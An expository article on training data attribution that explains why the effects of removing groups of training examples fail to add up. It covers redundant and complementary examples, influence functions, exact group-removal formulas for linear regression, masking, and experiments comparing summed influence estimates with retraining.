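# Non-additive interactions among training examples in group removal

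## What it means for removal effects to add up

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that studies how training data shapes a model's behaviour. A model learns from a *training set*, a collection of examples such as labelled photographs or passages of text. A training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit those examples. The most direct way to measure one example's contribution is to delete it, train again from scratch on the rest (*retraining*), and compare the two models. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trace this leave-one-out procedure to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work on regression.

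Many practical questions concern groups of training examples. A laboratory may want to know how one bad batch of measurements affected its model, or a company may want to divide credit among the crowdworkers who wrote its data. Retraining for every possible group takes too much computation, so the usual shortcut is to score each example once and add up the scores. This works only if the effects of the examples add, and often they don't, because some examples duplicate each other and others are useful only in combination with others.

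The *target function* is the quantity whose change we measure, such as the model's accuracy on a set of test questions or its loss (the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) on a single question. The *removal effect* of a set of examples is the target function's value after retraining without the set, minus its value after training on everything. This is called a single removal effect if the set has one example and a *group effect* if it has two or more. For a pair, the *interaction* is the group effect minus the sum of the two single removal effects.

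An effect here is the value after removal minus the value before, so a harmful removal has a negative effect on accuracy and a positive effect on loss. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, instead subtract the value after removal from the full-data value, which reverses the signs. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, note that statisticians usually use "influence" to mean the effect of adding weight to an example, which also reverses the signs.

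### A redundant pair and a complementary pair

Suppose two training examples, a and b, can each be included or removed while the rest of the training set stays fixed. Let v be the model's accuracy on a batch of yes-or-no questions. The other examples don't help with these questions, so a model trained without a and b can only guess and scores 0.50. Write v(both) for the accuracy when a and b are both present, v(a) when only a is, and v(none) when neither is. The numbers below are invented.

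Suppose that a and b state the same fact in different words.

| Present in training | Accuracy v | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.82 | – |
| b only | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| a only | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| neither | 0.50 | −0.32 |

Removing either example alone has almost no effect, since the other still supplies the fact. The single effects sum to −0.04, while the joint effect is −0.32, eight times as large. The interaction is −0.32 − (−0.04) = −0.28. Examples that can replace one another like this are *redundant*, and a group effect larger in magnitude than the sum of its members' single effects is an *amplification*.

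Adding exact copies of training points can reduce every single-point removal effect to zero. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) gives an example in which three training points have non-zero leave-one-out values, but all the values become zero after every point is duplicated. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the same for an idealised dataset made up of clusters, where one point is enough to cover its cluster. Once every cluster has at least two points, removing any single point has exactly zero effect, although removing a whole cluster still loses that cluster's value. Since the single-point effects are all tied, they provide no basis for ranking the points.

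Now suppose instead that a and b each hold one half of a two-step inference, and that the questions need both halves.

| Present in training | Accuracy v | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.80 | – |
| b only | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| a only | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| neither | 0.50 | −0.30 |

Here the single effects sum to −0.60, which would put the model at 0.20, far worse than guessing. The joint effect is −0.30, the same as removing one example. The interaction is +0.30, and the examples are *complementary*, meaning that they help only, or mainly, when both are present. Real image data seem to contain both kinds of pair. *ProxySPEX* (2025) searched for interactions among the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. It found redundancy among very similar images and complementary effects between images of different classes, which together shape the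 boundary between those classes.

The interaction comes straight from the four accuracies. Subtracting the two single effects from the group effect gives

[v(none) − v(both)] − [v(b) − v(both)] − [v(a) − v(both)] = v(both) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none).

The interaction is 0.82 − 0.80 − 0.80 + 0.50 = −0.28 for the redundant pair and 0.80 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.50 = +0.30 for the complementary pair. If the target function were loss, the signs would reverse, and redundant helpful examples would have a positive interaction.

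Removing redundant examples together has a larger effect than the sum of their single effects, while adding them together has a smaller one. Starting from v(none), adding either example of the redundant pair alone raises accuracy by 0.30, for a sum of 0.60, but adding both raises it by only 0.32. The interaction is −0.28 whether the examples are added or removed, but the single effects differ in sign and, in this example, also in size.

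This is why two seemingly contradictory criticisms of additive scores are both right. Hammoudeh and Lowd write that removing a coherent group often has a larger effect than the sum of its parts. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) write that the sum overestimates the effect of near-duplicates, but they are describing what happens when examples are added, where two near-duplicates together have roughly the same effect as one.

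### Constant, single, pair and higher terms

With two examples there are four accuracies and one interaction. Larger training sets need a way to keep count, and a standard piece of algebra supplies it. Let the training set consist of d units, each a single example or a bundle of examples that come and go together. Then the target function is a function v(S) of the subset S of units present, and one can always write it as

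v(S) = c(∅) + Σ c(i) + Σ c(i,j) + Σ c(i,j,k) + …,

where the sums run over the single units, pairs, triples and so on that lie inside S. There is one coefficient for every subset of units, 2^d in all, and they are unique. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (2008) credits the form to Hammer and Rudeanu. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, use it for training data. To recover a coefficient, take the values of v on all subsets of the set in question and add them with alternating signs. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) works this out for two elements, where c(∅) = v(none), c(a) = v(a) − v(none), and c(a,b) = v(both) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none). The pair coefficient is the interaction already computed. In these terms the redundant pair has coefficients 0.50, 0.30, 0.30 and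 −0.28, and the complementary pair 0.50, 0, 0 and 0.30.

Removal effects add up for every possible group exactly when all coefficients beyond the constant and the single terms are zero. In that case d + 1 numbers describe the whole function, so 24 units need 25 numbers instead of 16,777,216. Ilyas and colleagues gave the name *datamodel* to a surrogate that predicts the target function based on which training examples were included. A datamodel with this short form is linear and assigns each example one fixed contribution, regardless of which other examples are included.

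Interactions can also involve more than two examples. Suppose there are three interchangeable examples, any one of which raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80, and adding the others gives no further gain. Removing one or two of them from the full training set leaves accuracy unchanged, so every pair has an interaction of zero, but removing all three lowers accuracy by 0.30. Someone who tested only single examples and pairs would conclude that none of the three mattered. The expansion has single terms of 0.30, pair terms of −0.30 and a triple term of +0.30. The interaction that retraining would show for a pair is the sum of all coefficients whose sets contain both members, which here is −0.30 + 0.30 = 0.

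Heidari and colleagues give general formulas for such cases. The *interaction degree* is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient. If the model answers a question correctly only when k particular units are all present, then v is 1 when they are all present and 0 otherwise, and it has degree k. If any one of m interchangeable units is enough, then v(S) = 1 − Π(1 − z_i), where z_i is 1 when unit i is present and 0 otherwise. Multiplying out the product gives a term containing all m units, so the degree grows with the number of interchangeable units. Trained networks rarely behave in such an all-or-nothing way, but these simplified models show that pair terms are not always enough.

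### The influence function and why it is additive

Most attribution methods don't retrain the model. The classic one is the *influence function*, a first-order estimate of a removal effect. Heo and colleagues derive it in two steps, each replacing a curve with a straight line.

Let the trained parameters θ̂ minimise the average loss over N examples, (1/N) Σ ℓ(z_i, θ). Now give each example in a group S an extra weight ε, so that the parameters θ̂(ε) minimise

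(1/N) Σ ℓ(z_i, θ) + ε Σ_S ℓ(z_i, θ),

where Σ_S means a sum over the group only. At ε = 0 nothing has changed. At ε = −1/N the group's losses cancel out of the objective, which is the same as deleting the group.

The first step finds how the parameters move as ε leaves zero. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and that stays true for every ε, so one can differentiate the zero-gradient equation with respect to ε. Writing g_i for the gradient of example i's loss at θ̂, and H for the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, the result at ε = 0 is

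H · dθ̂/dε + Σ_S g_i = 0, and therefore dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ Σ_S g_i.

Following this slope in a straight line from 0 to −1/N gives a parameter shift of about (1/N) H⁻¹ Σ_S g_i.

The second step does the same to the target function f. To first order, f changes by its gradient times the parameter shift:

estimated removal effect of S = (1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ_S g_i = Σ_S [(1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_i].

The bracket on the right is the estimate for one example. The group enters the formula only through a sum of gradients, so the estimate for a group equals the sum of the estimates for its members, for any data. Heo and colleagues stress that this additivity comes from the approximation and does not show whether the true effects add.

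The first linear approximation uses the Hessian of the full training set, even though deleting a group changes the Hessian, and this omission accounts for under-estimation in linear regression. The second ignores the target function's curvature. Koh and colleagues note one case in which a group's influence is not the sum of its members' influences. When the target is the total loss on the removed examples, the target function itself changes with the group.

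Additivity also reduces the computation the method needs. Once each example has a score, finding the group of a given size with the largest estimated effect only requires sorting the scores and taking the top ones. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes this procedure as common to many practical methods, but criticizes it for ignoring interactions of every order.

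### Three reasons a summed estimate can miss

When a sum of influence estimates disagrees with an actual group retraining, it is tempting to blame interactions. They may not be the cause. The discrepancy splits exactly into parts:

measured group effect − summed estimates = (true group effect − sum of true single effects) + (sum of true single effects − summed estimates) + training noise.

"True" means averaged over the randomness of training, which makes two runs on identical data give different models. The first bracket is the interaction or, for larger groups, the whole non-additive part. The second contains the errors of the individual estimates, which would be there even for a group of one. Ilyas and colleagues similarly divide the error of datamodels into misspecification error (the best datamodel may not be linear), estimation error from training too few models, and the inherent noise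 of training.

Errors in the single estimates can be large. The derivation above assumed a smooth loss, an invertible Hessian and parameters that sit exactly at a minimum. Where these assumptions hold the estimates are good: Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which brought the technique into modern machine learning, compared estimated with actual changes in loss for the 500 most influential training points on a misclassified handwritten digit, and found a close match. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, confirmed the match for logistic regression but found a poor one for multilayer networks, and split the discrepancy into five components:

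- The formula describes a nudge to an already trained network, whereas retraining starts from fresh parameters and may settle somewhere else.
- Practitioners add a damping term to make the Hessian invertible, which in effect holds the parameters near their old values.
- Training usually stops short of the minimum, so part of what retraining changes is merely the result of training for longer.
- The straight-line approximation has an error of its own.
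- Computers solve the linear system involving H only approximately.

The first three dominated in every task they tried. For most of the networks, the errors from linearisation and from the solver were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks estimate fairly accurately what would happen if one removed the example while keeping the network's predictions close to what they were, which is different from the effect of retraining without it. This is somewhat reassuring for users looking for mislabelled data, but it means that a gap between a summed influence score and the result of retraining may not reflect any interaction among the examples.

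Training noise can affect a model's results more than the choice of training data does. Neural networks start from random parameters and see their data in random order, and *f-INE* (2025) shows that losses on particular test points vary markedly from run to run. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measures this noise by training many times on each of several hundred random halves of a dataset. It treats each outcome as the expected outcome for that half plus noise, and divides the variance of the noise by the variance of the expected outcome across halves. The median ratio over test queries was 0.19 for BERT, a language model, on a question-answering dataset, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. For a small image network on CIFAR-10 it was 3.43, so chance changed the result considerably more than switching to a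 different half of the data did.

Noise of this size makes a good predictor look bad. Vary and colleagues show that noise multiplies the correlation between predictions and outcomes by 1/√(1 + λ/R), where λ is the noise ratio and R is the number of runs averaged per subset. At λ = 3.43, even a perfect predictor of the expected outcome would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 against single runs and about 0.77 against averages of five. This shortfall comes from noise and is not evidence of non-additivity.

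Single removals are even harder to measure, because removing one example usually moves the target far less than swapping half the dataset. To measure them carefully, *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 small. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained the model once on all the data and once without each of 50 chosen examples. Runs with the same seed had the same starting parameters and data order, and deleting an example only shortened its batch from eight examples to seven, so much of the noise could cancel when the runs were compared.

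An interaction combines four such outcomes. If each comes from an independent run with standard deviation σ, the interaction has standard deviation 2σ, against √2 σ for a single removal effect. Suppose accuracy in the redundant pair's table varied by 0.02 between runs. One run per row would be enough to detect the interaction of −0.28, which has an error of about 0.04, but not the single effects of −0.02, which each have an error of about 0.028. With 100 runs per row, the errors fall to 0.004 and 0.003. More runs reduce only this noise. Separating an interaction from errors in the estimated single effects requires retraining without each member as well as without the group.

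## Removing several points from a linear regression

In linear regression, a formula gives the exact result of deleting any group of training examples without retraining. Least squares has a single best solution, so there is no training noise. Any gap between a group's effect and the sum of its examples' scores must therefore come from interactions or from errors in the scores, and the formula separates the two.

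Let x_i be the vector of input values for example i, starting with a 1 if the model has an intercept, and let y_i be its observed outcome. The model predicts x_iᵀθ, where θ contains d coefficients, and training finds the θ̂ that minimises the sum of squared errors over N examples. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs x_iᵀ, and let A = XᵀX. The target function in this section is tᵀθ̂, the model's prediction at a chosen input t.

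### Leverage and cross-leverage

The fitted values ŷ are a fixed linear mixture of the observed outcomes, ŷ = XA⁻¹Xᵀy. Statisticians call XA⁻¹Xᵀ the *hat matrix*, because it puts the hat on y. Its entry

h_ij = x_iᵀA⁻¹x_j

is the amount by which the fitted value at example i rises when the outcome of example j rises by one. The diagonal entry h_ii is the *leverage* of example i, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example pulls its own fitted value. The off-diagonal entry h_ij is the *cross-leverage* of i and j, and it can be negative. Both depend only on the inputs. The leverages always sum to d, so they average d/N: tiny when a few coefficients are fitted to a lot of data, and close to 1 when there are nearly as many coefficients as examples.

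In a small example, five points have inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and outcomes 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0. The least-squares line through them is flat at height 2. For these inputs, h_ij = 1/5 + x_i x_j/10. The two end points have leverage 0.6, their neighbours 0.3 and the middle point 0.2. These leverages add up to 2, one for the intercept and one for the slope. The cross-leverage of the two ends is −0.2 because raising the outcome at one end tilts the line and lowers it at the other.

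### The exact effect of removing a group

Let S be the group to remove, X_S its rows of X, and r_i = x_iᵀθ̂ − y_i the error of the full model on example i (prediction minus outcome). The coefficients retrained without S solve the least-squares equations of the remaining data,

(A − X_SᵀX_S) θ̂₋S = Xᵀy − X_Sᵀy_S.

Subtracting (A − X_SᵀX_S)θ̂ from both sides, and using Aθ̂ = Xᵀy, leaves

(A − X_SᵀX_S)(θ̂₋S − θ̂) = X_Sᵀr_S.

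*Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) gives an equivalent formula and extends it to ridge regression, where a penalty on large coefficients adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the bracket on the left.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, put the result in a form that needs only a small matrix to be inverted. Let M_S = X_S A⁻¹X_Sᵀ. This is the block of the hat matrix that belongs to the group, with the members' leverages on the diagonal and their cross-leverages off it. Then

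removal effect of S = tᵀA⁻¹X_Sᵀ (I − M_S)⁻¹ r_S.

For a single example the block is just the number h_ii, and the formula becomes

removal effect of i = tᵀA⁻¹x_i r_i / (1 − h_ii).

The numerator is the influence function's estimate, so in linear regression the influence function always underestimates the effect of removing a single point. The shortfall is 1% at a leverage of 0.01 and 60% at a leverage of 0.6. Because it varies from point to point, it can also change the points' ranking by influence. Hu and colleagues give an example in which one point has the largest influence estimate, but removing another, the one with the highest leverage, changes the prediction most.

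*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, with 1,000 points scattered around a line of slope −1 and one more point at x = y = 1,000,000. The fitted slope is almost +1, and deleting the outlier returns it to almost −1. But the outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its own error is nearly zero, and so is its influence estimate. Dividing the estimate by 1 − h_ii, which is also nearly zero, recovers the true effect.

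The vector (I − M_S)⁻¹r_S in the group formula has a simple meaning: it lists the errors that the *retrained* model makes on the removed examples. Write b_i = tᵀA⁻¹x_i for the weight of outcome y_i in the original prediction at t. The group effect is then

removal effect of S = Σ_S b_i × (error on example i of the model trained without S).

The influence function uses the same weights but takes the errors from the model trained on all the examples. Summing the exact effects of removing each example alone takes each error from the model trained without that example. Group removal in least squares is therefore non-additive only because the model's error on a removed example depends on which other examples were removed with it.

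### Which terms the approximations keep

As long as the remaining data still determine the coefficients, the inverse in the group formula expands into a series,

(I − M_S)⁻¹ = I + M_S + M_S² + M_S³ + …

Keeping only I gives the summed influence estimates, which ignore leverage entirely. Hu and colleagues prove that the series matches, term by term, the Taylor expansion in the weight of the removed group, so a second-order approximation adds M_S, a third-order one adds M_S², and so on.

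Multiplying each influence estimate by its own factor 1/(1 − h_ii) replaces M_S with a diagonal matrix that has 1 + h_ii + h_ii² + … as its entry for each example. This makes the estimated effect of removing any one example exact, but it omits cross-leverage at every order. The difference between M_S and this diagonal matrix gives the interaction, and the difference between the diagonal matrix and I gives the error in the uncorrected single-example estimates.

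### Two points: amplification and cancellation

For a pair the matrix inverse can be written out. With E(i) and E(j) for the exact single effects, Hu and colleagues obtain

E(i,j) = [(1 − h_ii)(1 − h_jj)(E(i) + E(j)) + h_ij(b_i r_j + b_j r_i)] / [(1 − h_ii)(1 − h_jj) − h_ij²].

If h_ij = 0, the effect of removing both points is exactly E(i) + E(j), however large the individual effects are. The effects also add exactly for a larger group if all its cross-leverages are zero.

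A nonzero cross-leverage affects both the denominator and the numerator. It is squared in the denominator, so whatever its sign, it makes the denominator smaller and inflates the sum of the single effects, which produces amplification. In the numerator, it multiplies the cross terms b_i r_j + b_j r_i, and the product can have the opposite sign to the single effects and offset them. If this leaves the pair with a smaller effect than one of its members alone, the result is *cancellation*.

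Both occur in the five-point dataset. Take the prediction at t = 0.8, which is 2 for the full data.

| Points removed | Exact group effect | Sum of exact single effects | Sum of influence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 and x = 2 | 3.93 | 1.40 | 0.44 |
| x = −2 and x = 2 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

The first pair shows amplification. Removing x = 2 alone raises the prediction by 1.80, and removing x = 1 alone lowers it by 0.40. Removing both raises it by 3.93, because the three remaining points rise steeply from left to right and no point on the right keeps the line lower.

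In the second pair, removing the right end alone raises the prediction by 1.80 and removing the left end alone raises it by 0.20, but removing both raises it by 1.33. Without the right end, the low point on the left tilts the line upwards. When that point is also removed, the line is flat again, at height 3.33. In the formula, the denominator increases the sum of the single effects from 2.00 to 2.67, and the cross terms then subtract 1.33. The exact single effects give a slightly worse group estimate here than the uncorrected influence estimates do, because they overestimate the change by 0.67 while the influence estimates underestimate it by 0.53.

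With one input and no intercept, the denominator is easier to interpret. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, write the change in the slope as a ratio:

θ̂₋S − θ̂ = Σ_S x_i r_i / Σ_rest x_i²,

where the lower sum runs over the examples that remain. The top and the bottom each change additively as examples leave, but their ratio does not. Every removal takes away some of the spread in x that held the slope in place, so the later removals act on a less stable fit. If the group stays the same size while the dataset grows, the bottom hardly changes and the effect approaches a plain sum. Konrad and Kuschnig derive the same ratio for one coefficient in a larger model, once the other inputs have been regressed out of both x and y.

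### Identical copies

Amplification is easiest to calculate for duplicates. Suppose the training set contains c identical copies of an example, each with leverage h. Every entry of M_S is then h, and the series adds up to 1/(1 − ch). Hu and colleagues show that

(effect of removing all c copies) / (effect of removing one) = c(1 − h)/(1 − ch),

which is always greater than c. The table gives some values for four copies.

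| Leverage of each copy | Group effect ÷ single effect | Share of group effect predicted by summed influence functions | Share predicted by summed exact single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.125 | 96% | 97% |
| 0.10 | 6 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.20 | 16 | 20% | 25% |
| 0.24 | 76 | 4% | 5% |

When a training set contains four copies of a point, additivity is a good approximation if each copy has a leverage of 0.01. At a leverage of 0.20, removing all four copies has sixteen times the effect of removing one, and summed influence functions predict only a fifth of it. The full effect is the summed prediction multiplied by 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, and influence functions include only the first term. Correcting for each copy's own leverage raises the factor from 1 to 1.25. The correction is small because a model trained on the other three copies still predicts the missing one almost as well as before.

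The product ch must stay below 1 for the remaining data to determine the coefficients, and the ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1. A tight cluster of similar inputs behaves in much the same way as exact copies, because its cross-leverages are close to its leverages.

### Rescaled influence functions

Leverages come almost for free once A⁻¹ is known, so exact single effects cost little more than influence estimates. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, extend the correction to other models. Let H be the Hessian of the training loss, here summed over examples instead of averaged, and let H_i and g_i be example i's own contribution to the Hessian and its gradient. Their estimate of the parameters after removing S is

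θ̂ + Σ_S (H − H_i)⁻¹ g_i.

The effect of removing each example is estimated with a Hessian that excludes that example's own contribution. In linear regression, this gives the exact effect of removing each example alone. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability p_i of one of two classes, this again means dividing the influence estimate by 1 − h_i, where h_i = p_i(1 − p_i) x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i is the generalised leverage. The correction requires no further matrix inversion.

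The method repairs the single effects and stays additive: the term for each member is the same whatever else is removed. Rubinstein and Hopkins want it that way, because additive scores make it easy to look for influential groups. Their accuracy theorem therefore has to limit the interactions by assumption. It compares the estimate with a single Newton step, a non-additive approximation that is exact for least squares. For a target function with gradient ∇f and a group of k examples, the gap between the two, measured along ∇f, is at most

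k² η (1 + 2C)(ε + CBδ), provided that k ≤ 1/(2δC).

Here C is 1/(1 − h) for the largest leverage h, B limits the size of any one gradient, and η limits how strongly any example's curvature overlaps with the gradient of the target. The important quantities, δ and ε, limit how much one example's curvature overlaps with another's curvature and with another's gradient, respectively, after rescaling by the Hessian. In linear regression, δ is the largest cross-leverage in absolute value, and ε is the largest product of a cross-leverage and an error. If both are zero, the bound is zero and the effects add exactly, as the two-point formula implied.

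Rubinstein and Hopkins expect δ and ε to be small in high dimension, because two random directions are then nearly orthogonal. For random Gaussian inputs, with N larger than d by a constant factor, they estimate cross-leverages of about √d/N, which makes the method accurate for groups much smaller than N/√d. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions covers groups of only up to about N/d². With 10,000 examples and 400 coefficients, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the first limit is 500 examples and the second is less than one. But duplicates are far from orthogonal. For the four copies with leverage 0.20, δ is at least 0.20 and C at least 1.25, so the theorem covers the removal of at most two examples, not all four.

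To test the method, Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions on five two-class problems: sound clips, cats against dogs, trucks against automobiles, dogs against fish, and spam email. The inputs were mostly features computed by pretrained networks, and there were many features relative to examples, with 2,048 for 1,800 dog and fish images and 3,294 for 4,137 emails. Some of the groups they removed were random, some were clusters of similar examples, and some consisted of examples with high estimated influence. For each way of choosing groups, they removed 40, ranging from 0.1% to 5% of the training set, and retrained without each one. They measured the predicted probabilities and the loss on test examples, and the loss on the original training set.

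In nearly every case the rescaled estimates were close to the actual effects, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated them. On cats versus dogs, the ordinary estimates even ranked the groups incorrectly, because the relation between estimated and actual effects depended on how the groups were chosen. The rescaled estimates also agreed closely with the Newton step. Since the Newton step includes interactions between the removed examples and the rescaled method does not, this agreement suggests that most of the underestimation in these tests came from poor estimates of the effects of removing single examples.

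In a further experiment, on film reviews with 512 features, the ordinary and rescaled influence functions agreed when there were far more reviews than features, but the ordinary one became less accurate as Rubinstein and Hopkins reduced the number of reviews. In another, on the dog and fish images, the two agreed only under strong regularisation, which penalises large coefficients and so reduces every leverage. The rescaled estimates also had visible errors on the sound clips and on the smallest samples of reviews.

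Rescaling also improves the estimate when only one example is removed. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the truck and automobile data, then estimated how deleting the copy would change the model's output on that image. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled ones came much closer.

The rescaled sum underestimates the effect of removing a large random group, as Rubinstein and Hopkins found in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025). Removing k of N examples at random takes away roughly a fraction k/N of the total curvature, which makes all the remaining effects larger. Each pair of examples interacts only slightly, but the many small interactions add up. Multiplying the rescaled sum by N/(N − k) corrects for this. In logistic regressions on 65,536 synthetic examples and on the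 film reviews, this correction made the rescaled sum much more accurate for large random removals. But the factor depends only on the fraction of examples removed, so it is about 1.05 for any group of 5% of the data, whether the group is a random sample or a cluster of near-duplicates.

### Masking in regression diagnostics

Statisticians knew about the problem with clusters long before machine learning adopted influence functions. They called it *masking*, in which one outlier hides another. The usual diagnostics such as Cook's distance delete one point at a time and measure how much the fit changes. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010) explains why this works for one outlier and can fail for several. When one of them is left out, the others still distort the fit, so the omitted point looks normal. The reverse error is *swamping*, where outliers distort the fit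 so much that good points look abnormal. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) shows both errors in a classical regression on simulated data. Its own method limits how far outliers can pull the fit and makes neither error on that data.

Huang and colleagues trace the discussion of masking to Hampel's 1974 work and a 1980 textbook by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch. In 1984 Gray and Ling pointed out that the off-diagonal entries of the hat matrix contain information about how pairs of points interact. Later studies of pairs found that the degree of masking depends on the errors, the leverages and those off-diagonal entries, the same quantities that appear in the two-point formula.

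Even the sum of exact single effects can fail to predict the effect of removing just two outliers. Huang and colleagues consider a regression through the origin with one point at (λ, λ) and another at (λ, λ + a), where a is any fixed number, and let λ grow. The fitted slope approaches 1. Deleting either point hardly changes the slope, because the other point is in almost the same place, and the sum of the two exact single effects tends to zero. Deleting both gives the slope fitted to the remaining data, which can be any value.

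Their simulated example has 1,000 points around a line of slope −1, with x close to 0, and ten more points near x = 25 that lie well above that line. The slope is 0.52 with all the data and −0.99 without the ten. Summed influence functions and summed exact single effects both predicted that no removal of 1% of the data could change the slope's sign. If the ten points were identical and sat at x = 25, each would have a leverage of about 0.096, so ch would be about 0.96. By the formula for copies, removing all ten would then change the slope more than 200 times as much as removing one, while summing the exact single effects would predict a change only ten times as large.

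The same failure occurred with real house prices. In a sample of 340 houses from Ames, Iowa, Huang and colleagues regressed sale price on swimming pool area. Removing three houses changed the slope from 208 dollars per square foot to −7. Both sums again predicted that the sign would not change.

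## Removing large related groups from logistic regression

Logistic regression has no exact formula for the effect of removing a group, so finding the true effect requires retraining. But with a penalty on large coefficients, the training loss has a single minimum, and retraining on the same data always gives the same model. So, as in least squares, errors in the estimates can't come from training noise.

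In 2019, Koh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of summed influence functions on large groups, using logistic regression. Earlier studies of accuracy had mostly removed single points, although the statistician Daryl Pregibon had noted in 1981 that influence estimates tend to be conservative. Koh and colleagues removed up to a quarter of the training data at once. They had reason to expect poor estimates, because points in tight clusters can mask one another's influence.

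### The 2019 experiments

Koh and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five datasets and chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predict hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 | 68.2% |
| Enron | Detect spam email | 4,137 | 3,289 | 96.1% |
| Dogfish | Tell dogs from fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 98.5% |
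| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 | 92.1% |
| CDR | Decide whether a text says that a chemical causes a disease | 24,177 | 328 | 67.4% |

They tried to make the estimates fail by grouping examples that resemble each other or push the model the same way. Five methods produced 100 groups each, with sizes evenly spaced from 0.25% to 25% of the training set:

- examples with similar values of one randomly chosen feature
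- examples from one cluster of inputs
- examples from one cluster of loss gradients
- random examples from one class
- random examples from the whole training set

The other two methods started from six test examples, three picked at random and the three with the highest loss. For each test example, Koh and colleagues built 100 groups of training examples with large positive influence on its loss and 100 with large negative influence. In total, there were 1,700 groups per dataset, or slightly fewer for MNIST, because each digit makes up only about a tenth of its images, too few to fill the larger single-class groups.

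For each group, they used influence functions to predict the effect of removing it, then retrained without the group to measure the actual effect. They did this for three target functions. The *test prediction* is θᵀx for a test input x, which in a two-class problem is the log-odds of one class. The *test loss* is the loss on that test example. The *self-loss* is the total loss on the removed examples. Of the three, only the self-loss has a group influence estimate that isn't the sum of the estimates for the individual examples.

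The predicted and actual effects put the groups in nearly the same order. Koh and colleagues measured a Spearman rank correlation, which equals 1 when two orderings match exactly, of between 0.89 and 0.99 across the datasets and target functions. The predicted sizes were much less accurate. A predicted effect usually had the right sign but was too small, and the errors were often large in both absolute and relative terms.

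Test loss was an exception to the under-estimation, because the estimates were reliably too small only for groups whose removal raised the loss. For groups whose removal lowered it, the predicted improvement could be larger than the actual one. Intuitively, a loss can't fall below zero, but a linear estimate can predict any amount of improvement.

Differences in group size alone could produce part of the high correlations between predicted and actual effects. The largest groups were 100 times the size of the smallest, and larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects. Koh and colleagues partly addressed this for the groups chosen by influence. They drew some small groups from only the most influential examples and others from a wider pool, so that small groups didn't always have the highest average influence.

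### The one-step Newton approximation

To explain the errors, Koh and colleagues compared the predicted and actual effects with a third quantity, the *one-step Newton approximation*. Let H be the Hessian of the full training objective, summed over examples and including the penalty. For a group S, let g_S be the sum of its members' loss gradients and H_S the sum of their Hessians, all evaluated at the trained parameters θ̂.

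At θ̂ the gradient of the full objective is zero. Once the group is gone, the gradient of what remains is −g_S and its Hessian is H − H_S. Newton's method replaces the remaining objective with a quadratic bowl that has this gradient and Hessian, then moves to the bottom of the bowl. The resulting shift in the parameters is

Δ = (H − H_S)⁻¹ g_S,

and the Newton estimate of the group effect is f(θ̂ + Δ) − f(θ̂). The influence function uses H⁻¹g_S instead, so it keeps the curvature that the group itself contributed. In least squares the objective really is a quadratic bowl, and the Newton shift is the exact shift from the previous section.

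Suppose a model has one parameter and a total curvature of 10, and a group of four identical examples has a total gradient of 3 and a total curvature of 4. For removing the group, the influence function gives a parameter shift of 3/10 = 0.30, and the Newton step gives 3/6 = 0.50. For removing just one of the examples, the Newton step gives 0.75/9 = 0.083, and four times this is 0.33. So of the 0.20 difference between the two group estimates, 0.03 comes from errors in the single-example influence estimates and 0.17 comes from interaction among the examples.

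The influence function can use one inverted Hessian for every group, but the Newton step requires a new inversion for each. This takes far more computation, so Koh and colleagues left MNIST out of this comparison.

### Where the error comes from

The total error splits into two parts:

actual effect − influence estimate = (actual effect − Newton estimate) + (Newton estimate − influence estimate).

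On the four datasets that Koh and colleagues tested, the Newton estimates of the test prediction were close to the actual effects, with somewhat more error on Diabetes. Most of the error in the influence estimates therefore lay in the gap between influence and Newton. This gap has the form

∇fᵀ[(H − H_S)⁻¹ − H⁻¹]g_S + ½ Δᵀ(∇²f)Δ + a remainder from the third derivative of f.

The term with the square bracket comes from the change in the Hessian. The term with ∇²f comes from the curvature of the target function, which is zero for the test prediction because it is linear in θ. For test loss, the curvature term is never negative, so it adds to a predicted rise in loss but counteracts a predicted fall, which explains the exception.

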